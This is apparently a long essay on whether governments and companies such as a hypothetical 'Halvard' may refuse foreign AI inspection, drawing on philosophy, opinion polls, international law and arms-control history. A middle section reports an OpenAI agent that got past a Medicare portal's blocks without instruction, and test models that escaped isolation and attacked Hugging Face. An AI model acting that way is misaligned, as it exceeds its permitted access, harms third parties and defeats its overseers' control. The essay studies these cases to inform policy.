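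A group agent is an organisation that forms aims and acts on them through its own procedures. List and Pettit think such an agent can bear responsibility, provided it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge that choice, and has control over what it does. They discuss the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the manslaughter case against the company and several of its employees collapsed. If only individuals can be responsible, people may be able to organise their business so that nobody answers for a disaster.

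Being responsible does not entitle an agent to the same concern that we owe to people. An agent must understand reasons and act on them to be responsible, but it matters for its own sake only if its life can go well or badly for it. A baby is responsible for nothing, yet we owe it a great deal of care. A company may be responsible for what it does without being owed care for its own sake. Suppose Halvard closes, all its staff find equally good jobs, its shareholders get full value for their shares and its customers lose nothing. It is hard to name anyone the closure has hurt. The same holds for states, which a court can order to pay damages without supposing that they can suffer.

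Some followers of Kant would object that we owe respect to any agent who can act for reasons, whether or not it feels anything, and a company that meets List and Pettit's conditions looks like such an agent. But Halvard's owners can rewrite its aims, split it in two or merge it with a rival, and nobody thinks that doing so enslaves or kills anyone. List and Pettit call group agents persons in a thin sense, because such agents can make and keep commitments. They still hold that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other creatures that can feel. A group should therefore have only the rights that serve such individuals. Halvard can have a right to keep its secrets, because secrecy helps it pay wages and encourages research, but a legislature may limit the right when it does more harm than good.

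David Ciepley reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013). He argued that business corporations depend on powers that only a state can give. Two friends can agree to share the profits of a workshop, but no agreement between them can stop one friend's creditors from seizing the tools. The law protects a corporation's property from its shareholders' creditors, and the shareholders' own property from the corporation's creditors. A company that depends on the state in this way has a weak claim to a natural freedom from public inspection.

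Granting a status doesn't entitle a state to attach any condition it likes. A state registers marriages, for example, but may not demand to inspect the couple's bedroom. Halvard's managers and engineers keep the rights to privacy and fair treatment that they had before they joined the company. Ciepley's argument also applies only to the state that grants the powers. Suden could make inspection a condition of incorporation there, but a foreign coalition could not rely on Suden's grant without Suden's agreement.

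### Three refusals

The accounts differ most clearly when only the refuser changes. In the first case, Norland is a democracy whose parliament openly debated the inspection treaty and voted not to join. In the second, a general rules Norland, censors the press and makes the same decision alone. In the third, Halvard refuses after Suden has replaced the biased inspector. Each time, the inspection goes ahead and does no ordinary harm. The table shows whether it still wrongs someone, according to each account. French wrote about companies, so extending his view to states is an inference, but ministries, like companies, have organisation charts and policies.

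| Account | Democracy | Dictatorship | Company | What one would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vattel | Yes, the nation | Yes, the nation | No, it is subject to its own sovereign | Whether the nation threatens others' enforceable rights or the common safety |
| Walzer | Yes, if outsiders use force | Presumably yes, if outsiders use force | No, it is not a political community | Whether there is massacre, slavery, expulsion or revolt, and what kind of pressure outsiders use |
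| Luban and Beitz | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | How the inspection affects each person, inside and outside |
| Margalit and Raz | Yes, if it humiliates or weakens the people | Perhaps the people, not the general | No, it is seldom central to its members' lives | What members feel and lose, and whether others get the same treatment |
| Altman and Wellman | Yes, if the state is legitimate | Usually not | No, it does not do a state's work | How the state treats human rights at home and abroad |
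| Stilz | Yes, if citizens accept the institutions as their own | Probably not | No | Whether citizens can speak freely, and who knew about the programme |
| French | Yes, on the same reasoning | Yes, on the same reasoning | Yes, as a moral person | Whether the decision followed the organisation's own procedures |
| List and Pettit | Only if the right to refuse serves individuals | Only if the right to refuse serves individuals | Only if the right to refuse serves individuals | Who gains and who loses from the right |
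| Ciepley | Not his subject | Not his subject | Not if inspection is a fair condition of its powers | What the state granted, and on what terms |

A democracy's refusal has the widest support, though some of that support depends on facts that a government might prefer to hide. The accounts disagree most about the dictatorship. Vattel's reasoning supports the general's refusal because it depends only on the nation's independence from other nations. French's reasoning could support it too, if the general followed his regime's own procedures. That result is strange, and it counts against treating orderly decision-making as enough for moral standing.

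Altman, Wellman and Stilz would first ask how the general treats Norlanders. Foreigners would find this hard to judge, because a government that bars inspectors from its data centres can also bar journalists from its prisons. Walzer would say that foreigners should give such a regime the benefit of the doubt. That is sensible when they are considering a war, since a mistake would kill people, but it seems much too generous when they are considering only a visit by unarmed officials or a refusal to sell the regime chips.

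Of these accounts, only French's gives Halvard moral standing of its own. His argument shows that Halvard can intend and decide, but that doesn't show that anyone can wrong it. Halvard's earlier complaint about the biased inspector was really on behalf of its owners and staff.

### Whether a refusal expresses the people's will

Most accounts that favour democracies assume that a democratic government speaks for its people. Pollsters can test this in the United States by asking Americans whether they agree with President Trump's rejection of global AI rules.

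The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor* reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it too fast. About 81 per cent of all respondents thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, while 45 per cent thought it highly important to compete with China. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

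Earlier surveys had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the figure at 63 per cent in February. In a February–March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 per cent, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AP-NORC result is therefore unlikely to be a brief reaction to one week's news.

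These figures make it hard for the administration to claim that Americans want AI to advance as fast as possible, but they do not show that Americans would welcome foreign inspectors. Someone can want slower AI and prefer that only American officials enforce it. People may also have trusted officials to judge a technical question, or have voted for Trump for reasons unrelated to AI.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), another poll from the same month, reports more mixed views: Americans would slow AI down, but very few would stop it completely, and most think the country must develop it faster than China. These views are compatible, but like the votes of Halvard's directors, they are hard to turn into policy. Americans are most likely to get both a slower pace and a lead over China if China slows down too. The public's wishes are therefore a reason for the kind of agreement that requires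 inspection, even if few people have thought about inspectors.

Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI, so a foreign government that wanted to act on the American people's will would struggle to identify anyone who represents it. In December 2025, 28 per cent of registered voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent preferred state governments, 24 per cent preferred Congress and only 11 per cent chose the president, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party on AI.

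Even a poll that asked directly about inspection and found strong support would not give foreigners permission to force their way in. Americans can vote for a Congress that wants a treaty, as some may have done in November, and Walzer would say this is their decision to make at their own pace. The poll does more to weaken one argument for refusing inspection. A president who refuses because "the people" must govern themselves owes some answer to people who say they want AI under tighter control.

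No poll could settle the matter in the general's Norland, since people who fear the police may tell a stranger whatever sounds safe. Halvard has no electorate. Its managers answer to shareholders, and their refusal does not express the will of the public and may not express that of the staff. American companies that ask the public to trust their judgment instead of an inspector's begin with little public trust. Twenty-seven per cent of Americans trust businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup (2026), down from 31 per cent a year earlier.

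### What people lose when outsiders overrule them

Defenders of group claims can grant that governments often misrepresent their people and still insist that the people lose something when outsiders take a decision away from them. Walzer imagines a country, which he calls Algeria, where a revolution has ended in a harsh religious and military dictatorship that has deep roots in the country's history and culture. The Swedish government has a chemical that would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat if it were put into the water supply. It would erase their political and religious culture without leaving them any sense of loss. Women would become equal citizens, and everyone would have civil liberties. Walzer is certain that the Swedes should not use it.

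An individualist can agree with him, but on the ground that the Swedes would be drugging millions of people without their consent, so the example doesn't prove that the group has a claim of its own. The bloodless annexation of Norway is a better test, because it leaves everyone's mind and rights intact. Norwegians would still lose a parliament that they can blame and replace, and where they argue in their own language about what kind of country to have. Good Swedish laws would not make up for that loss. Each Norwegian's share of it looks tiny if one counts only votes, but she valued the shared institution, which can't be divided into private shares.

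This seems to be the strongest case for group claims, and it does not require Norway to have feelings as a person does. It also explains why people who have lived under foreign rule defend their independence so fiercely, even when their own rulers treat them badly. Walzer cites former colonies as evidence that political communities are still real and separate enough for this to matter. Officials from powerful countries can easily underrate the loss because they have seldom suffered it.

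Egypt's experience helps show when an inspection causes such a loss. In the late 1870s the country owed European lenders a great deal of money, and a British and a French controller supervised its revenue and spending. In early 1882 an Egyptian assembly claimed the right to vote on the part of the budget that did not go towards the debt. The controllers opposed this, and by the end of September British troops had occupied the country, partly because of the debt. Having foreigners read the accounts was humiliating, but it was far worse for Egyptians to lose control of their government just as their assembly was starting to make decisions.

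An AI inspector who counts chips and publishes the total is like an auditor, and Norland's parliament can still decide what to do. If the ministry has hidden its programme, legislators may learn about it from the inspection, so even an unwanted inspection could give Norlanders more control over their own institutions. But an inspector who can stop a training run that parliament has approved takes a decision away from Norlanders. Under MIRI's draft, some training runs would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and that power needs a much better justification than a visit does.

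The argument does not apply well to companies. Halvard's shareholders can sell their shares and its engineers can take other jobs, while few people can leave their country so easily. When an inspector overrules the board, the shareholders and engineers mostly lose money or a project they cared about, and a government can compensate them for the money. A newspaper or a church has a better case, since its members may have organised to live by convictions that an official could suppress. An AI developer founded to pursue a moral mission might make a similar claim for its research, but this would be a weak objection to letting inspectors count its chips.

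## Whether risk to outsiders overrides the right to refuse

Even if Norland and Halvard matter morally as much as a person does, they would have only the freedom a person has, and nobody is free to put the neighbours in serious danger. A man who keeps dynamite in his flat can't turn away the fire inspector by saying that his home is private, and the neighbours needn't wait for an explosion before they complain. It is harder to say how much danger is enough to override a refusal, since almost everything people do endangers somebody a little.

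### Nozick on risky acts

Robert Nozick was one of the strictest philosophical defenders of individual liberty, but even he had difficulty with risk. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked what people may do when an act might violate someone else's rights but probably won't. Killing a stranger violates her rights, but it is much less clear whether exposing her to a one-in-a-million chance of death does.

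Nozick saw no principled way for a theory of natural rights to decide how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. A single cut-off for every kind of harm would be too crude, because a chance that hardly matters when the loss is a penny matters a great deal when the loss is a life. Lowering the cut-off as the harm gets worse could rule out too much. If stealing a penny violates a right, then imposing a tiny chance of death, which most people would pay more than a penny to avoid, seems to violate one too, in which case nearly everything would be forbidden.

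Another option is to allow risky acts as long as whoever does them compensates the victims. Nozick objected that people would still fear some harms even if they were sure of being compensated. Compensation would also be impossible after a catastrophe that left no one to pay or receive it.

Nozick also considered what society owes to people whose risky acts it forbids. He argued that if society bars someone with epilepsy from driving, the people made safer should compensate that person, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary activity that most others may continue. He did not extend this to someone who plays Russian roulette on unwilling people, or to a manufacturer whose process is unusual and dangerous.

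Training the largest AI models is much more like using an unusual manufacturing process than like driving, because few organisations do it and hardly anyone's daily life depends on being allowed to. On Nozick's reasoning, outsiders could therefore forbid a sufficiently dangerous training run without owing the developer anything, and an inspection is a much lighter burden than a ban. But he gives no figure for "sufficiently dangerous", so a developer who thinks its model is harmless can accept his reasoning and still refuse inspection.

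### Risks that people may impose

Defenders of refusal can reply that a right against any risk, however slight, would forbid many ordinary activities. Pilots fly over other people's houses, and cooks on the ground floor could set fire to the flats above. If any slight danger to foreigners entitled them to inspect its source, they could inspect every airport and chemical plant that posed one.

In 2003, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to drive. Even people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Drunk driving does not meet the condition, because hardly anyone would be better off under a system that allowed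 it.

Norland's hacking model fails too, because it endangers patients in foreign hospitals who get nothing in return. Halvard's freight planner probably passes, since the risks look small and cheaper transport benefits many people.

The case is harder when a company's model might speed up medical research but might also escape the company's control. The company's investors and customers would benefit first, while a farmer in Malawi who has never used AI would share the danger equally. She might still benefit overall if new medicines reached her. But the company would hold much of the evidence about how dangerous the model is. If it says the risk is worth it for her but lets no outsider examine that evidence, it is asking her to trust the people who profit from the model.

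This puts the burden of justification on whoever imposes the risk. It does not show that the examiner must be foreign, since a competent regulator in the company's own country might be enough.

### The no-harm rule from 1941 to 2025

International law has moved in a similar direction. The no-harm rule requires states to take due care towards other states, and it applies despite *Lotus* and *Nicaragua*.

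The classic case on cross-border harm concerned a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted into Washington state and damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The smelter stayed open but had to limit its emissions and record them with instruments. The case is an encouraging precedent for monitoring, although Canada had accepted the tribunal's authority by treaty. The standard of proof is less encouraging for anyone worried about harm that AI has not yet caused, because the farmers could point to damage that had already happened.

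In the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for the mines in its waters and said that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The court inferred that Albania knew about them because it watched the channel closely and could have seen the minelaying from the shore. Because a state's exclusive control of its territory often keeps victims from getting direct proof, the court said they may rely more on circumstantial evidence. A government that keeps inspectors out of its data centres therefore can't count on a lack of direct evidence to protect it in court.

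In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international rules, adopted articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities. They apply to lawful activities, expressly including those with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. A state should assess such an activity before authorising it, notify the states the activity may affect, and normally wait up to six months for their reply. If they object, it should consult them and take their interests into account, but it may then go ahead. It may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, provided it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through "physical consequences", so they apply more clearly to an explosion at a plant than to stolen files.

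The International Court of Justice has since made parts of this binding as customary law. In 2015 it held that Costa Rica should have assessed the effects of a road it was building along a river on the Nicaraguan border, even though Nicaragua hadn't proved that the road caused significant harm. A state can therefore breach the duty to assess a risk even if no disaster follows. The court also said that if an assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult its neighbour where that is needed to decide how to prevent the harm.

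The court's advisory opinion on climate change, of 23 July 2025, extended the duty of care to the global climate. The judges held that the duty binds states whether or not they have joined the climate treaties, and that it requires them to regulate private companies. How much care a state must take depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and applying this one to AI is an argument by analogy because it concerned the environment. But it makes it harder for Norland to argue that it has no duties to its neighbours because it has not signed a treaty.

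### Whether due care includes foreign inspection

For a state, due care includes assessing serious risks, supervising its own companies, and often providing notice and consultation. None of these authorities extends it to admitting foreign inspectors.

Some states have agreed by treaty to give up the right to refuse inspection in certain disputes. Under the 1997 UN convention on shared rivers, one party to a dispute can require a fact-finding commission, and the other must let it enter its territory and inspect relevant facilities. Neither the United States nor China has joined the convention. An AI treaty could copy the procedure, giving a worried neighbour a way to get answers without first proving that harm had occurred.

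Governments also disagree about whether the duty of care covers harm done through computer networks. Germany and Japan have said it does. In 2021 the United States said it had not found enough state practice to support such a general obligation, and Britain took a similar view. If an AI agent in California broke into a hospital's computers in Europe, the American government might therefore deny that it had breached any legal duty.

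### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

That situation is now plausible. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

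Without a password, the agent got the portal's server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Nobody had told it to break in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them.

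OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The team emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, and staff noticed the message the following afternoon. Australia was responsible for some of the delay, since the agency took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and shut the portal down, and Albanese's office heard only on 19 September. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. It was possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

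OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but conceded that it should have given notice sooner with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend.

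OpenAI has since started monitoring its training in real time, and it warned the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is a large improvement, but Australia still depends on the company to notice and report problems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing old training runs after a more serious incident. In July, it was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The company later admitted that early signs of trouble "could have triggered an earlier response", as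 quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

Hugging Face is an American company, so the attack is better evidence of failed containment than of harm across borders. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* noted that the danger developed through a sequence of actions, as the agent found a weakness, obtained credentials and moved between systems. A single answer or test score could not have revealed that danger.

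Inspectors who concentrated on chips would probably have missed both incidents, even if they had counted every chip at OpenAI and measured every training run. They would have had a better chance of catching them if they could read the agents' logs, or if a law had required prompt reports.

### Australia's response since October

On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to report security breaches and let independent evaluators examine their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse the checks. The government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take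 reasonable steps to stop a model doing harm. The police have not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

A parliamentary committee then worked out some of the details in a final report with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee would also bar regulators from using a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, presumably so that companies report more.

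None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, but its announcement did not set a starting date or specify which models would be covered (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

The plan, like LaForge and Orr's proposal for middle powers, would make inspection a condition of market access, so Australian officials would not need a right to enter American data centres. Both are weak against military projects with nothing to sell. If a company refused inspection and left the Australian market, its AI agents could still reach Australian websites from abroad.

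### What the incidents do not show about catastrophe

Albanese himself called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The agent entered an outdated portal holding mostly aggregate statistics, using a method Kwon described as "not super-sophisticated". Breaking into such a portal does not show that an AI system could bring down a power grid or design a pandemic, let alone defeat every attempt to switch it off. The agent seems to have been looking for an answer to a question, and there is no sign that its goal was to hurt anyone.

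But the small amount of damage is also poor evidence that OpenAI had taken an acceptable risk. An encyclopedia article, *Risk Ethics*, describes an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before an exceptionally heavy load crosses it, although there is a 50 per cent chance of collapse. If the bridge holds and we judge him only by the outcome, he did the right thing. But engineers can't use that standard to decide whether to reinforce a bridge, because they have to decide before they know the outcome.

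The incidents are better evidence for the narrower claim that an AI system can harm people in another country without anyone ordering it to. Its developer may take weeks to find out, and the victims may never find out on their own. These risks are enough to justify reporting rules and some outside checks, even if nobody expects a catastrophe.

### Estimates of catastrophic risk

The case for intrusive inspection and for bans rests on much greater dangers, and experts disagree widely about how likely these are. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss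 of control.

Some prominent people are far more worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which covers more than extinction. But Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity as "complete B.S." in October 2024.

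These people were answering different questions, and all of them spoke before the incidents of 2026. But most of their disagreement would remain even with better wording. Hinton and LeCun know the technology about as well as anyone, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award.

### Eight million expected deaths

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a bad event by how bad it would be. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing all of the world's roughly 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, nearly seven times the number of road deaths worldwide each year. If inspections reduced that chance by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent, they would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. Exposing a company's trade secrets or embarrassing a ministry seems trivial by comparison.

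The expected number of deaths depends almost entirely on the assumed probability of catastrophe. Lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the expected deaths from 8 million to 8. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth, since a catastrophe of this kind has never happened.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor an accepted theory, so their percentages are personal judgments that look like measurements. A good record of forecasting elections and wars may not help them, because it is weak evidence that they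 can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent risk.

Critics also point out that a large enough disaster can make even a very improbable story seem decisive. Someone could answer the argument for inspection by claiming a 0.1 per cent chance that uninspected AI will discover the only cure for a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. That would also come to 8 million expected deaths, but counted against inspection. Multiplying probabilities by deaths doesn't help anyone choose between two guesses, and it ignores who takes the risk and who profits from it, which matter so much to Hansson.

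These are good reasons not to base a treaty on a single percentage, but they don't justify treating the danger as zero. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, distinguishes decisions where the probabilities are known from the far more common ones where they aren't, and argues that it would be irrational to ignore early signs of danger just because they fall short of scientific proof. He adds that people reasonably demand more certainty when more is at stake. A man who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, but if someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he will sensibly refuse, without needing to estimate the chance that it holds a bullet.

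Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, has similarly warned that by the time the evidence about advanced AI is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of the technology. This is a fair reason to inspect early, but on its own it is a weak reason to forbid something, because anyone could say the same of almost any new technology.

### A duty to be checked and a duty to stop

It takes less evidence to justify checking a project than stopping it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the business committee of the British House of Commons, lists the lack of independent verification and the lack of a "power to stop" as separate gaps in British law. The committee wants a regulator with both powers, including the power to pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

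An example with invented numbers shows how much lower the threshold for inspecting an AI project can be than the threshold for halting it. Suppose a dangerous project would do 1,000 units of harm, halting a project would mean losing 100 units of benefit, and inspecting it would mean losing 1. If the chance that the project is dangerous is *p*, letting it continue unchecked leads to an average loss of 1,000*p*, so halting it outright is better than doing nothing only if *p* is above 10 per cent. If inspectors can always recognise a dangerous project, inspecting it and halting it only when necessary leads to an average loss of 1 + 100*p*, which is better than doing nothing if *p* is above about 0.11 per cent.

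A government that accepts LeCun's view of extinction risk might still want inspections to catch lesser dangers. Someone unsure whether the risk is 0.2 or 5 per cent would not need to decide between the two before supporting inspections, because on these numbers inspections are worthwhile at either figure, while an outright halt is not worthwhile even at the higher one.

The example assumes that inspectors can recognise danger, which nobody can yet do reliably with advanced AI. They may be able to confirm that a training run used 10²⁵ FLOP without learning whether the resulting model could escape its makers' control. Supporters of a universal ban therefore want a fixed limit as well, but setting one requires estimating how likely the danger is, and those estimates are disputed.

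The duty to be checked also doesn't determine who does the checking. The man with the dynamite has to admit the fire inspector, but not every nervous neighbour. Halvard can fulfil the duty by opening its files to an independent regulator in Suden, provided that the regulator takes danger to foreigners as seriously as danger to Sudenese. But if Norland's government checks its own defence ministry's secret project, it has a conflict of interest. Norland's neighbours therefore have a stronger moral claim to an outside inspection of the ministry than of Halvard.

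## Whether inspection can protect secrets

Norland's neighbours may have a good claim to inspect its defence ministry, but the ministry may also have good reason to fear inspection. Inspectors checking whether the ministry's AI model could attack foreign hospitals would probably also learn how the ministry protects Norland's own networks. Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and have sometimes found ways to show inspectors one thing without revealing another.

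### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive and often leave both rivals no safer than before, yet rivals seldom agree to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse full inspection because inspectors would also see weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side look everywhere.

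In their mathematical model, an agreement must meet two conditions. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to make cheating unprofitable, which sets a minimum level of openness. It also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can work, even if both sides want one.

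Suppose State A needs ten visits a year to State B's bases to be confident that B isn't cheating, but after six visits it would know enough about B's air defences to attack successfully. B can't safely allow as many visits as A needs. If engineers built a sensor that gave A the same confidence with three visits, the two states could agree without trusting each other any more.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was, because they could make the monitoring as thorough as they liked. That seems too optimistic for AI, because a state that halts its own training and then discovers that its rival has cheated has lost time because of the agreement.

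The years between the world wars fit the theory well. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies, because limits on those would have required inspectors. British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies Britain had, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. Coe and Vaynman also study the Cold War and Iraq, and the three settings together account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They suggest that secrecy explains many failures of arms control, though three settings are too few to show that it explains most.

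### Where AI data centres fit

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies 24 weapon technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration). If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widely used, they will see more unrelated secrets when they do.

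| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with narrow inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements possible, often with close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: hardly any agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. The features that make an AI system military are likely to be hidden in its code, and both armies and companies will use AI for many purposes.

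Their forecast concerns agreements that would restrict military AI but not civilian AI. A cap on training would instead cover both, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts against the cap whether the developer is an army or a hospital. Inspectors would only need to tell large training runs from other computing, which researchers have begun to do in the laboratory with power sensors. They would also be inspecting something large, which Daley calls a physical industrial installation.

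A large data centre is therefore more distinguishable than AI in general, but no less integrated, since one cluster can serve shoppers, intelligence analysts and generals on the same day. This makes it more like aircraft than cyber weapons, so an agreement looks possible if the inspections are narrow.

Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to verify by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this would have hurt the economy. A training cap similarly makes inspection easier, but it also restricts civilian models such as a hospital's. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could regulate behaviour instead. A ban on using AI to attack hospitals, for example, would not require anyone to enter a data centre, but other states could respond only after the damage was done.

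### The test-ban talks

The 1963 disagreement over whether to have three or seven inspections came at the end of a much longer argument about spying. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so American negotiators wanted people to visit suspicious sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the standard American figure in the early 1960s as 20 visits a year, based on sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

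That implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site in 20 visits, a 53 per cent chance in seven and a 27 per cent chance in three. Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors and probably done better, provided they could recognise a test site when they reached it.

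The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often maintained that more than three visits a year would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He had some reason to be suspicious. Burr and Montford report that President Eisenhower had seen inspection as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is the kind of secret Coe and Vaynman have in mind.

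The proposed number of inspection visits changed several times. Moscow proposed three in August 1960, then withdrew the offer in November 1961 and complained of "NATO spies", according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted two or three, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The two sides had talked informally, without an interpreter. Washington lowered its demand to seven in February 1963, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

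In April the American and British ambassadors proposed a fixed total of inspections, believed to be 30, over seven years, or just over four a year, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections, as the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records. Three weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

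Secrecy alone is unlikely to have caused the failure, because the two sides' positions differed by about one visit a year. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead in nuclear weapons, regardless of what inspectors could verify. Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that the technique was real but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

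### A sensor at the factory gate

The same two rivals later agreed to much more intrusive inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed visits "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. Under the 1987 treaty, each side instead continuously monitored one of the other's missile factories. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

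Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. This was a very favourable case for inspection because a missile is a large object that has to pass through a gate, whereas a trained model can leave a data centre through a cable.

### Chemical plants and American exceptions

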